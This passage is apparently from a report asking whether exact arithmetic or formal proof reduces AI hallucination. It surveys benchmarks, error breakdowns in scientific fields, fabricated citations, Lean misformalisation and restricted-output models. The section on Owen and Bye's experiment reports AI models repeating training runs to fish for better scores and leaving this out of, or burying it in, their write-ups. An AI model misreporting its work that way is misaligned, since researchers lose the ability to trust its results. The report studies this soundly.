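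Transfer has limits even within mathematics. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a solution method with the test problems. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons. For example, training on geometry problems solved with the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) helped models use that principle in number theory more than training on number theory problems solved another way. Recalling the year a paper was published shares neither a topic nor a method with long multiplication, so there is little reason to expect practice at one to improve the other.

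Habits can transfer more widely than skills, but not predictably. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes how the model Qwen3-4B learned to put a box around its answers to mathematics problems but seldom did so for other questions. When the training text also gave the reason for the box, the model boxed nearly all its answers outside mathematics too. Even a neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set raised the rate outside mathematics to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. If a formatting habit depends on such details, a developer cannot assume that training a model to be careful with numbers will also make it careful with facts.

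### Current models that excel at mathematics

The strongest models now solve nearly all the problems in some very hard mathematics tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on one of them, Tier 4 of FrontierMath. If skill at mathematics were enough to prevent hallucination, Astra should rarely state a false fact.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures factual recall with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

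The benchmark defines its hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

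As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting as the most accurate model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (correct minus wrong) of 67, so it answers about 12% wrong. The other 9% are partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, which is 12/21, or about 57% (51% to 63%, because the published scores are rounded). A user who asks it 100 such questions therefore gets about 12 false answers, even though the rate is 57%.

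Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Argon failed on more than half of Mohsenvand's thousand-digit sums, so it evidently does not need exact arithmetic at that length to decline factual questions it cannot answer.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%, and Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B on an earlier version of the test. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so readers need to see the accuracy alongside the rate.

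Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, had a hallucination rate of 51% on the version of the test in use in September 2026. That is, when it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a false one about half the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% and an accuracy 4 percentage points lower than Astra's.

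OpenAI's own figure for Astra is far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI changed the reported hallucination rates on launch day, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the performance users get. Rates of 2% and 51% can both be correct for Astra because they come from different tests.

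A model that knows more can still hallucinate at a higher rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But it also attempted more of the questions that it could not answer, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%.

Factual recall has improved quickly overall. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models had net scores only slightly above 0. Among models with public weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that larger ones are generally more accurate, as expected if storing more facts requires a larger model.

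Comparisons between finished models cannot establish what caused a change, because developers alter many things at once. Astra's lower hallucination rate may be unrelated to its mathematical skill. But a single model that excels at mathematics and still states false facts would refute the claim that mathematical skill prevents hallucination.

### Transfer in each direction

The best-supported effect of mathematics training on factual questions is a change in how often models abstain. Models trained on mathematics problems became less likely to abstain when only correct answers were rewarded, and more likely to when "I don't know" was also rewarded, so the subject did not determine the result. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved some reading and reasoning scores, which might reduce errors when a model works from a supplied text. None of these experiments made a model exact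 at arithmetic and then compared how many facts it invented before and after.

Factual training appears to transfer mildly to mathematics. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on trivia questions to make its factual answers more reliable. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the trained model did as well as the original, and slightly better when it reasoned before answering.

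Teaching a model to abstain can lower its mathematical accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 55% to 47% on one set of competition problems but stayed at 70% on another set. When half were unanswerable, its average accuracy across the mathematics tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

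## Which errors in scientific work are arithmetic errors?

Even if arithmetic training doesn't improve a model at other tasks, it can still remove arithmetic errors. How much this helps a scientist depends on what share of the model's errors come from calculation rather than from the steps before and after it.

### The stages of a scientific answer

Suppose a chemist collects the gas from a reaction in a 24-litre vessel, at 25 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, and asks a model how many moles of gas there are. (A mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules.) The usual formula is the ideal gas law,

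n = PV/RT,

where n is the number of moles, P the pressure, V the volume, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvins. A temperature in kelvins is the Celsius value plus 273.15. With P = 101,325 Pa, V = 0.0240 m³, R = 8.314 J/(mol·K) and T = 298.15 K, the answer is

n = (101,325 × 0.0240) / (8.314 × 298.15) = 0.981 mol.

If the model enters the temperature in Celsius (25) instead of kelvin, it gets 11.70 mol, about 12 times too much, even though the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

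The model could also go wrong at any other stage of the answer.

| Stage | What goes wrong | False output |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The chemist wants to know the amount of hydrogen, but some of the gas is water vapour | "0.981 mol of hydrogen" |
| Choosing the formula | The model turns the formula upside down | 1.019 mol |
| Finding constants and data | The model overlooks the temperature and assumes 0 °C | 1.071 mol |
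| Converting units | The model enters 25 instead of 298.15 | 11.70 mol |
| Computing | The model makes a mistake in the division | 0.918 mol |
| Interpreting | The model treats the amount of gas as proof that the reaction has finished | "The reaction went to completion" |
| Citing | The model invents a source for the value of R | A handbook page that does not exist |

Only 0.918 mol is an arithmetic error. A chemist would probably notice 11.70 mol, because one mole of gas takes up about 24 litres under these conditions. The errors behind 1.019 and 1.071 mol are easier to miss, and a calculator would reproduce both answers.

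### How much perfect arithmetic could gain

Let s be the share of a model's wrong answers that are wrong only because of a computation error. Perfect arithmetic would correct those answers but leave at least 1 − s of the wrong answers still wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, 12 of them only because it miscalculated. Then s is 12/40, or 30%. Perfect arithmetic would leave 28 wrong answers, 70% of the original 40, and raise accuracy from 60% to 72%. Accuracy could end up slightly below 72%, because an arithmetic error sometimes cancels out another error, and correcting only the arithmetic would then make a right answer wrong.

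The word "only" in the definition matters because many wrong answers contain several errors. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) examined the wrong answers of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on physics questions. Calculation errors appeared in 55.0% of them, but 89.7% contained a misapplied concept. At most 10.3% therefore had no conceptual error, so s cannot be higher than 10.3%.

### What counts as a calculation error

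Researchers define calculation errors differently. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday and scientific calculations, gives almost the same gas example and classes using the gas constant without converting the temperature to kelvins as a "wrong assumption". *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering calculations for hypersonic vehicles, classes an incorrect conversion as a "unit error", separate from an "arithmetic error". *PhysElite* (2026), which covers olympiad physics, includes arithmetic, substitution and unit conversion in its "numerical mistake" category. The answer of 11.70 mol could therefore count as a numerical error in one study and not in another.

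Many studies also count algebra mistakes, such as a lost minus sign in a long derivation, as calculation errors. A program that only evaluates numbers would not correct these mistakes, so the share of "calculation errors" in a published breakdown is often higher than the share that exact arithmetic could remove.

### Physics

Calculation errors can still be a large share of the total. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on theoretical physics problems they built from published papers. In 43 of the problems, they changed a condition in the original paper and asked what followed. The models attempted these problems once without tools and once with tools for symbolic computation and lookup. The researchers gave each wrong part of an answer one main label and compared 209 pairs of answers.

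| Main error | Wrong parts without tools | Wrong parts with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |
| Total | 295 | 208 |

Without tools, calculation errors were the largest category, at 42% of all errors. With tools, they fell by almost half, and DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max each solved nine more problems completely.

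But conceptual errors did not fall. Even if the tools had removed all 123 calculation errors and nothing else, 172 of the 295 wrong parts (58%) would have remained. The models also had different reasoning budgets in the two settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

The mix of errors varied between models. On another 63 problems, which the models attempted without tools, 29 of GLM-5.2's 47 wrong parts were calculation errors. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 wrong parts, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, for example because the model stated a result without the derivation the problem asked for. Exact calculation would therefore help GLM-5.2 much more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

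*PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each with a code interpreter, on 100 research tasks based on recent papers in *Physical Review Letters*. For most of the models, 45% to 55% of errors came from choosing the wrong concept or formula, and 20% to 30% were algebraic or numerical mistakes. Access to a tool that calculates exactly therefore did not eliminate calculation errors, presumably because the models still had to decide when to use it and what to enter.

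Another 8% to 13% were derivation errors, including made-up formulas and assumptions, which the researchers attribute partly to hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 differed, with 64% of its errors classed as "incomplete". In many of these, it tried the same derivation repeatedly and added unsupported assumptions to keep the argument consistent.

An older breakdown for condensed matter physics is similar. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), misuse of concepts and models made up 66.5% of errors for GPT-4o, 56.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 51.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Mathematical or logical errors typically made up 20% to 30%, and unit errors less than 2%. These shares are rough because GPT-4o inferred the cause of each error, including its own.

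The shares also change as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that conceptual errors dominated among weaker models but were uncommon among stronger ones. When the stronger models failed, they miscalculated, gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question required, or answered a different question. So s may be higher for a stronger model, but there are fewer wrong answers to correct.

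### Chemistry and medicine

*ChemPro* (2026) lists persistent arithmetic mistakes among the models' typical failures in chemistry. The models made them in equilibrium calculations and in stoichiometry (working out how much of each substance a reaction uses or produces), even when they had set up the problem correctly. Exact arithmetic would fix these mistakes, but not the unit conversion errors on the same list.

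The most detailed breakdown of errors comes from medicine. MedCalc-Bench is a set of about 1,000 patient descriptions, each with a question such as how well the patient's kidneys are working. To answer, a model must choose a medical formula or scoring rule, find the right values in the description, and do the calculation. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases and graded each stage separately. Under this stricter grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

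They also tested how a model's errors change when it can calculate exactly. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions in four ways: by reasoning in writing, by writing Python code for a computer to run, by reasoning with the relevant formula supplied, and by writing code with the formula supplied. The table shows how many errors of each kind it made. One answer can contain several errors.

| Error | Reasoning only | With code | With formula | With both |
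|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the text | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Sex, race or similar adjustment | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |
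| Total | 2,460 | 2,322 | 1,308 | 983 |

Code removed 79% of the arithmetic errors but only 6% of all errors. The model made more errors of several other kinds when it wrote code, especially in finding the values. Supplying the formula without code removed 47% of all errors.

The counts are approximate, since another language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 46 answers, its labels for arithmetic errors matched those of medical experts 74% of the time. But the differences between the columns are much too large for labeling noise to explain easily.

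One of their cases combines correct arithmetic with a false formula. High blood sugar distorts a patient's sodium reading, and doctors correct for this. For a patient with a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, the formula in the question gives

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2.

The model instead calculated

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4.

The model multiplied and added correctly, but it used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100. Wang and colleagues class this as a hallucination. The original benchmark marked the answer as right because it accepts anything within 5% of the true value. The researchers warn that such an error could lead to the wrong fluid or insulin treatment in a critically ill patient.

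Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, also found that recalling the formula was the main difficulty. When the prompt included the formula, the accuracy of the model GLM-4.6V rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that formula recall accounts for about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty, imprecise arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values for 3 to 5. The estimate for formula recall is the best supported because it comes from a direct comparison. The arithmetic estimate may be too low, since GLM-4.6V had access to Python and may have used it for some calculations.

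Some apparent errors came from the benchmark itself, so even a model that made no mistakes would score below 100% on it. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 mistakes in the programs that produce the benchmark's official answers. A misspelled word in one program, for example, caused it to ignore liver disease in every patient who had it. When a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, retried the questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong, 58 answers still disagreed with the official ones. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the disagreements to the benchmark and 29 to the model, and could not decide about the other 10.

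Some number skills require little or no arithmetic. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical notes. Most could find a requested value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing or combining values. Their accuracy also fell when the same information appeared in a different style of note, which is a problem with reading the numbers, since the numbers themselves stay the same.

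An earlier healthcare study is much less informative. Malghan (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Accuracy of Large Language Models in Numerical Reasoning Tasks*, reports that a model solved 84.1% of 1,000 problems, such as calculating drug doses, and that a fact-checking step improved accuracy by about 11%. The design has several weaknesses:

- Malghan describes the model only as a modified version of GPT-3, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.
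- The fact-checking step compared the model's answers with a database of verified results. This works only if someone has already solved the problem.
- The reported figures imply 291 "true negatives", but every problem had a correct answer, so it is unclear what a true negative would be.
- Malghan does not break the errors down by cause.

Accuracy was about 75% on some multi-step problems and up to 90% on simple ones. Faulty arithmetic could explain the gap, but so could misreading values or choosing the wrong method. The study therefore cannot show how much exact arithmetic would help.

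### Fabricated references

All of these benchmarks pose questions that involve a calculation or derivation, so they provide little evidence about other false statements in scientific writing, such as references to papers that do not exist. Such a reference may contain a year, a volume and page numbers, but none of these comes from a calculation.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who checked about 125 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

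Topaz told Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had once added a false reference to his own manuscript. He had checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor noticed. In the worst paper the audit found, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

Topaz also said the audit did not establish the cause. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear in large numbers. But businesses that sell ready-made papers, and weak checks at journals, may also have contributed.

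*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives stronger evidence that AI is involved. It covers 111 million references in papers from four collections, in fields including biomedicine, physics and social science. The rise in hallucinated references was greatest in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. By its estimate, papers from 2025 alone contain at least 146,932 hallucinated references.

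Studies of individual fields also found increases in hallucinated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

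The exact rates are uncertain, because software easily mistakes a badly formatted reference for a fabricated one. In the computing education study, the researchers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. After rechecking the papers' source files, the researchers revised the rate to about 0.14%.

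The increase may also be ending. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If the increase is ending, the improvement may have nothing to do with arithmetic, since a model or an editor can catch a false reference by looking it up.

### Conclusions stronger than the data

A scientific report can also mislead when every number in it is correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. For comparison, the researchers used a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

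Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training and left out gains that did not come from the method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Yet both models implied success in their write-ups. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

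Exact arithmetic does not prevent false claims based on selective reporting. Suppose a useless method leaves the true score at 50, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a model runs the method ten times and reports only the best result, that result will be about 53 on average. The model may have calculated all ten scores correctly, and the best run may really have scored 53, but the claim that the method gained 3 points is still false.

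The transcripts show that both models recognised the effect of the repeated runs, but Owen and Bye do not know how far the models intended to mislead. They conclude that a person would have to carefully check all research done by such a model.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected them for both papers. According to R&D World, these reviewers criticised weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions, and one wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact.

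These studies show that models capable of running complex experiments can still draw conclusions that the experiments do not support. The studies cover only a handful of models and three research questions in total, so they do not show how often AI write-ups overstate their results.

### Exact answers from inexact measurements

Exact arithmetic also cannot make a measurement more accurate. In the gas example, the exact result of the formula begins 0.98103165, but the chemist does not know the pressure, volume or temperature to that many digits.

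Suppose the pressure is uncertain by 100 Pa, the volume by 0.0002 m³ and the temperature by 0.5 K. Relative to the measured values, these uncertainties are about 0.10%, 0.83% and 0.17%. If the measurements are independent, the relative uncertainty of the result is

√(0.10² + 0.83² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.86%.

The uncertainty is about 0.008 mol, so the chemist should report 0.981 ± 0.008 mol. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic introduces an error of roughly one part in 10¹⁶, and removing that error would leave the 0.008 unchanged. If a model reports the amount of gas in the vessel as 0.98103165 mol, the measurements do not support that precision, even though every digit follows from the formula.

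Rounding the constant also introduces an error. R is 8.314462618 to ten digits, and with this value the result begins 0.980977. The exact calculation with 8.314 was therefore about 0.00005 mol too high.

Some measurement errors do not show up in the stated uncertainty. If the thermometer always reads 2 K too high, the result will be about 0.7% too low, however many readings the chemist takes and however exactly the model averages them. The ideal gas law is also an approximation, so the gas may deviate slightly from it.

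Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the volume. To learn the amount of gas more precisely, the chemist needs a better measurement of the vessel.

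## Do proof checkers and restricted outputs earn the stronger claim?

Some developers go beyond reporting good test scores and say that their system's design rules out hallucination. Harmonic and Lanyon AI rely on mathematical proofs that a program can check, and TypeSafe AI limits its model to a list of permitted answers. Each design provides a real guarantee, but it covers only some of the false statements a system can produce.

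### From a question to a checked proof

Formal verification is a mechanical check that a proof or program satisfies a statement written in a formal language such as Lean. For example, using it to find out whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even takes four steps.

1. The person asks the question in words.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement: for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k + 1 and b = 2m + 1 for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n.
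3. A person or a model writes a proof: a + b = 2k + 1 + 2m + 1 = 2(k + m + 1), so n = k + m + 1.
4. Lean checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic, and accepts or rejects it.

The guarantee comes from step 4. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement in step 2 is a theorem, provided the file adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip part of a proof. It doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how many false proofs it produced first, because Lean rejects the false ones.

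Lean cannot check step 2, because the original question is in ordinary language. If the model wrote "even" where the user wrote "odd", Lean would accept a proof that two even numbers have an even sum. This error is called misformalisation: the formal statement does not match the intended meaning, so a valid proof establishes the wrong thing.

Misformalisation can be hard to spot even in a few lines of code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the following example. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, let r = 1/(n + 1), and conclude that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The conclusion looks trivial, but no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Both n and r are therefore undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so in the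 Lean version n is 0, r is 1, and the proof passes.

### Harmonic's guarantee

Harmonic develops Aristotle, a model that writes its proofs in Lean. In July 2025 its chief executive, Tudor Achim, said that within the quantitative domains Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". Dataconomy (2025) also reported that Harmonic planned to extend the model to physics, statistics and computer science. According to The Decoder, the guarantee is based on chains of proof that lead back to mathematical axioms.

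Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle has since performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 96.8% on a code verification benchmark, and produced verified solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. Other people can confirm such results themselves. According to AI CERTs, Lean users downloaded one of Aristotle's proofs and found that it passed on their own computers. They also asked for a run on a stronger version of the problem, since the check does not measure how important a theorem is.

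The guarantee is weaker when Aristotle also has to write the formal statement. *From 67% to 97%* (Rivin, 2026) tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. It produced a complete, verified proof for 97.6% of them. But only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem, so for about a third of the problems it had proved a different theorem from the one in the book.

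If a system presents such a proof as the answer to the user's question, the user receives a false claim that the problem is solved. Achim's guarantee holds for the formal theorem. It would also hold for the user's question if someone competent had written or checked the formal statement.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a wrong proof of a true claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this for a translation would wrongly conclude that Lean had confirmed the original proof.

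The usual procedure encourages such substitutions. The model writes a candidate proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the result with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined a far more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether smooth flows can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI proved in 2026 that they can. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company released a paper and a Lean version, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean version differs from the paper.

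- **A weaker bound.** One step solves an equation with a given source F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution by using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. To control two derivatives of the solution, for example, the paper uses six derivatives of F and the Lean version uses seven.
- **A different bound.** Another step limits the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity. Lean's bound also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and the proof takes another route. The paper's bound does not follow from it.

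The first mismatch is in an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink like 1/|k|³, where |k| is the distance from the centre of the grid. The Lean version uses a fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative. Both sums are finite because any power above 2 is enough, so this mismatch is no reason to think the paper's bound is false.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's paper contains an error either. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say it does not check every intermediate result in the paper. This matters to mathematicians who want to understand the argument or reuse parts of it, and they need to review the paper as they would any other.

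They also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text is well defined enough to translate faithfully. The proof uses a family of polynomial equations for which this question is even harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Like the inevitability theorems for hallucination, this result does not predict how often a translator will fail on ordinary texts.

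In practice, one large project went badly. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

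Better automatic checks may help. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accept a formal statement only if it compiles in Lean and two models from different developers both classify it as matching the original. In a random audit, the test's results matched the majority verdict of human judges in 91.5% of cases. The test rejected some faithful statements but rarely accepted an unfaithful one, which would be the more serious error.

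### Lanyon AI and the specification

Lanyon AI, founded by former Princeton researchers, applies proofs to scientific software. In its August 2026 launch announcement, the company describes its agent's code as "provably correct by its very construction" (Lanyon AI, 2026). It is targeting simulations for aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy, where errors can be dangerous.

Its chief executive, Jonathan Gorard, warns about the common practice of having a language model write code and then a Lean proof that the code is correct. He says this carries a risk of misformalisation, "where the code and the proof don't actually match". Lanyon's system works in a different order:

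1. A language model writes a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should do.
2. Conventional software, with no language model involved, expands the specification into code and a proof at the same time.
3. If the proof fails, the system produces no code and the model tries again.

This should remove the risk Gorard describes, because the code and the proof come from the same specification. But a language model still has to translate the user's request from ordinary language into that specification. If the model mistranslates the request, the software will produce code for the wrong task and prove that the code matches the specification.

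The announcement says that the agent generates code only if it can prove the specification "correct", but a proof can only check the specification against a formally stated requirement. If someone has stated that a simulated fluid must never gain or lose mass, for example, a proof can show that the specification meets that requirement, but not that the engineer wanted to simulate that fluid.

Lanyon's design may still make mistakes easier to find. The company describes its specification language as highly condensed, and an engineer can review a page of equations more thoroughly than thousands of lines of code. The announcement gives no figures for how often the specifications match what users asked for.

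### An exact solution to the wrong equation

Suppose a soil scientist asks how fast a raindrop 2 mm across hits the ground after falling 1,960 metres. A model writes the specification

dv/dt = g, with v = 0 at the start,

where v is the drop's speed, t is time and g is 9.8 m/s². The solution is v = gt, and the drop falls a distance of ½gt². It therefore takes 20 seconds to reach the ground and lands at

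v = 9.8 × 20 = 196 m/s.

Verified code would return exactly 196, with a valid proof that this solves the equation. But the equation leaves out air resistance. A real drop speeds up only until the drag of the air balances its weight, which happens at a speed of about

√(4 × g × d × ρ_water / (3 × C × ρ_air)).

Here d is the diameter of the drop (0.002 m), ρ_water and ρ_air are the densities of water and air (1,000 and 1.2 kg/m³), and C is the drag coefficient, about 0.5 for a drop of this size. The result is

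√(4 × 9.8 × 0.002 × 1,000 / (3 × 0.5 × 1.2)) = 6.6 m/s.

The verified answer, 196 m/s, is about 30 times too high. Every step of the proof is valid, and the answer would be correct in a vacuum, but the checker has no information about air resistance.

The specification is short enough that a physicist would quickly notice the missing drag term. Someone who knows about drag can add it, and the system can then verify code for the better equation. But the value of C has to come from experiments because a proof can't supply it.

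### Models that can only choose an answer

TypeSafe AI's model Jev avoids invented text by writing no text at all. In the launch post, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, writes that it "can't" hallucinate. A developer sends Jev some data and a set of questions. As TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains, each question has one of three types:

- a Choice selects an option from a list;
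- a Score rates the data against a rubric;
- a Noul gives a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a statement is to be true.

The developer sets the possible answers in advance, so Jev cannot return an invented reference unless someone has included it among them. It also cannot return a word where the software expects a number, which programmers value because a malformed answer can crash a program.

A well-formed answer can still be wrong. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype, unrelated to Jev, that turned factory shift logs into structured summaries. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none met the team's requirements.

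Jev can likewise choose the wrong label. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had it sort customers' messages into 77 categories. When Jev gave its answer a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time. Islam then used 50 messages with known labels to rescale the probabilities, which cut their error by a third. Such rescaling makes doubtful answers easier to recognise but does not correct them, because the top label stays the same.

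TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers it gives a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that this cannot hold for every user. Suppose two companies receive messages with the same wording, but 70% of them are spam at one company and 30% at the other. Jev returns the same probability for the same message and question, so it must be wrong for at least one of the companies. Molas recommends that users treat the probabilities as scores and adjust them with their own labelled data.

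Whether Jev hallucinates therefore depends on the definition. If a hallucination must be invented text, Almeida is right, though Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calls this "close to a definitional guarantee". On the broad definition, a false label counts if the system presents it as true. Suppose a researcher uses Jev to sort medical papers, and Jev gives a probability of 0.98 that a study assigned its patients at random when the study did not. If the researcher's software records the study as randomised, the resulting review contains a false statement, even though Jev wrote no words. Cornelißen (2026), in *Jev*, likewise concludes that the design excludes type errors but not hallucinations.

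Jev also shows that this kind of guarantee has little to do with arithmetic. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, the model cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

A restricted model can be a good choice for sorting. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a recruitment company that uses Jev to reduce 6,000 candidates for each job to 2,000. In a test on 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom employers later asked to meet. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept 93.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, but Jev cut the cost by 88%. Jev's shortlists contained no invented candidates, but they left out about one in 19 of the people the employers wanted. Jev writes no explanation, so a reviewer has little information about why it left someone out. Neely considers this a serious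 loss in regulated decisions.

### Which scientific claims a proof can settle

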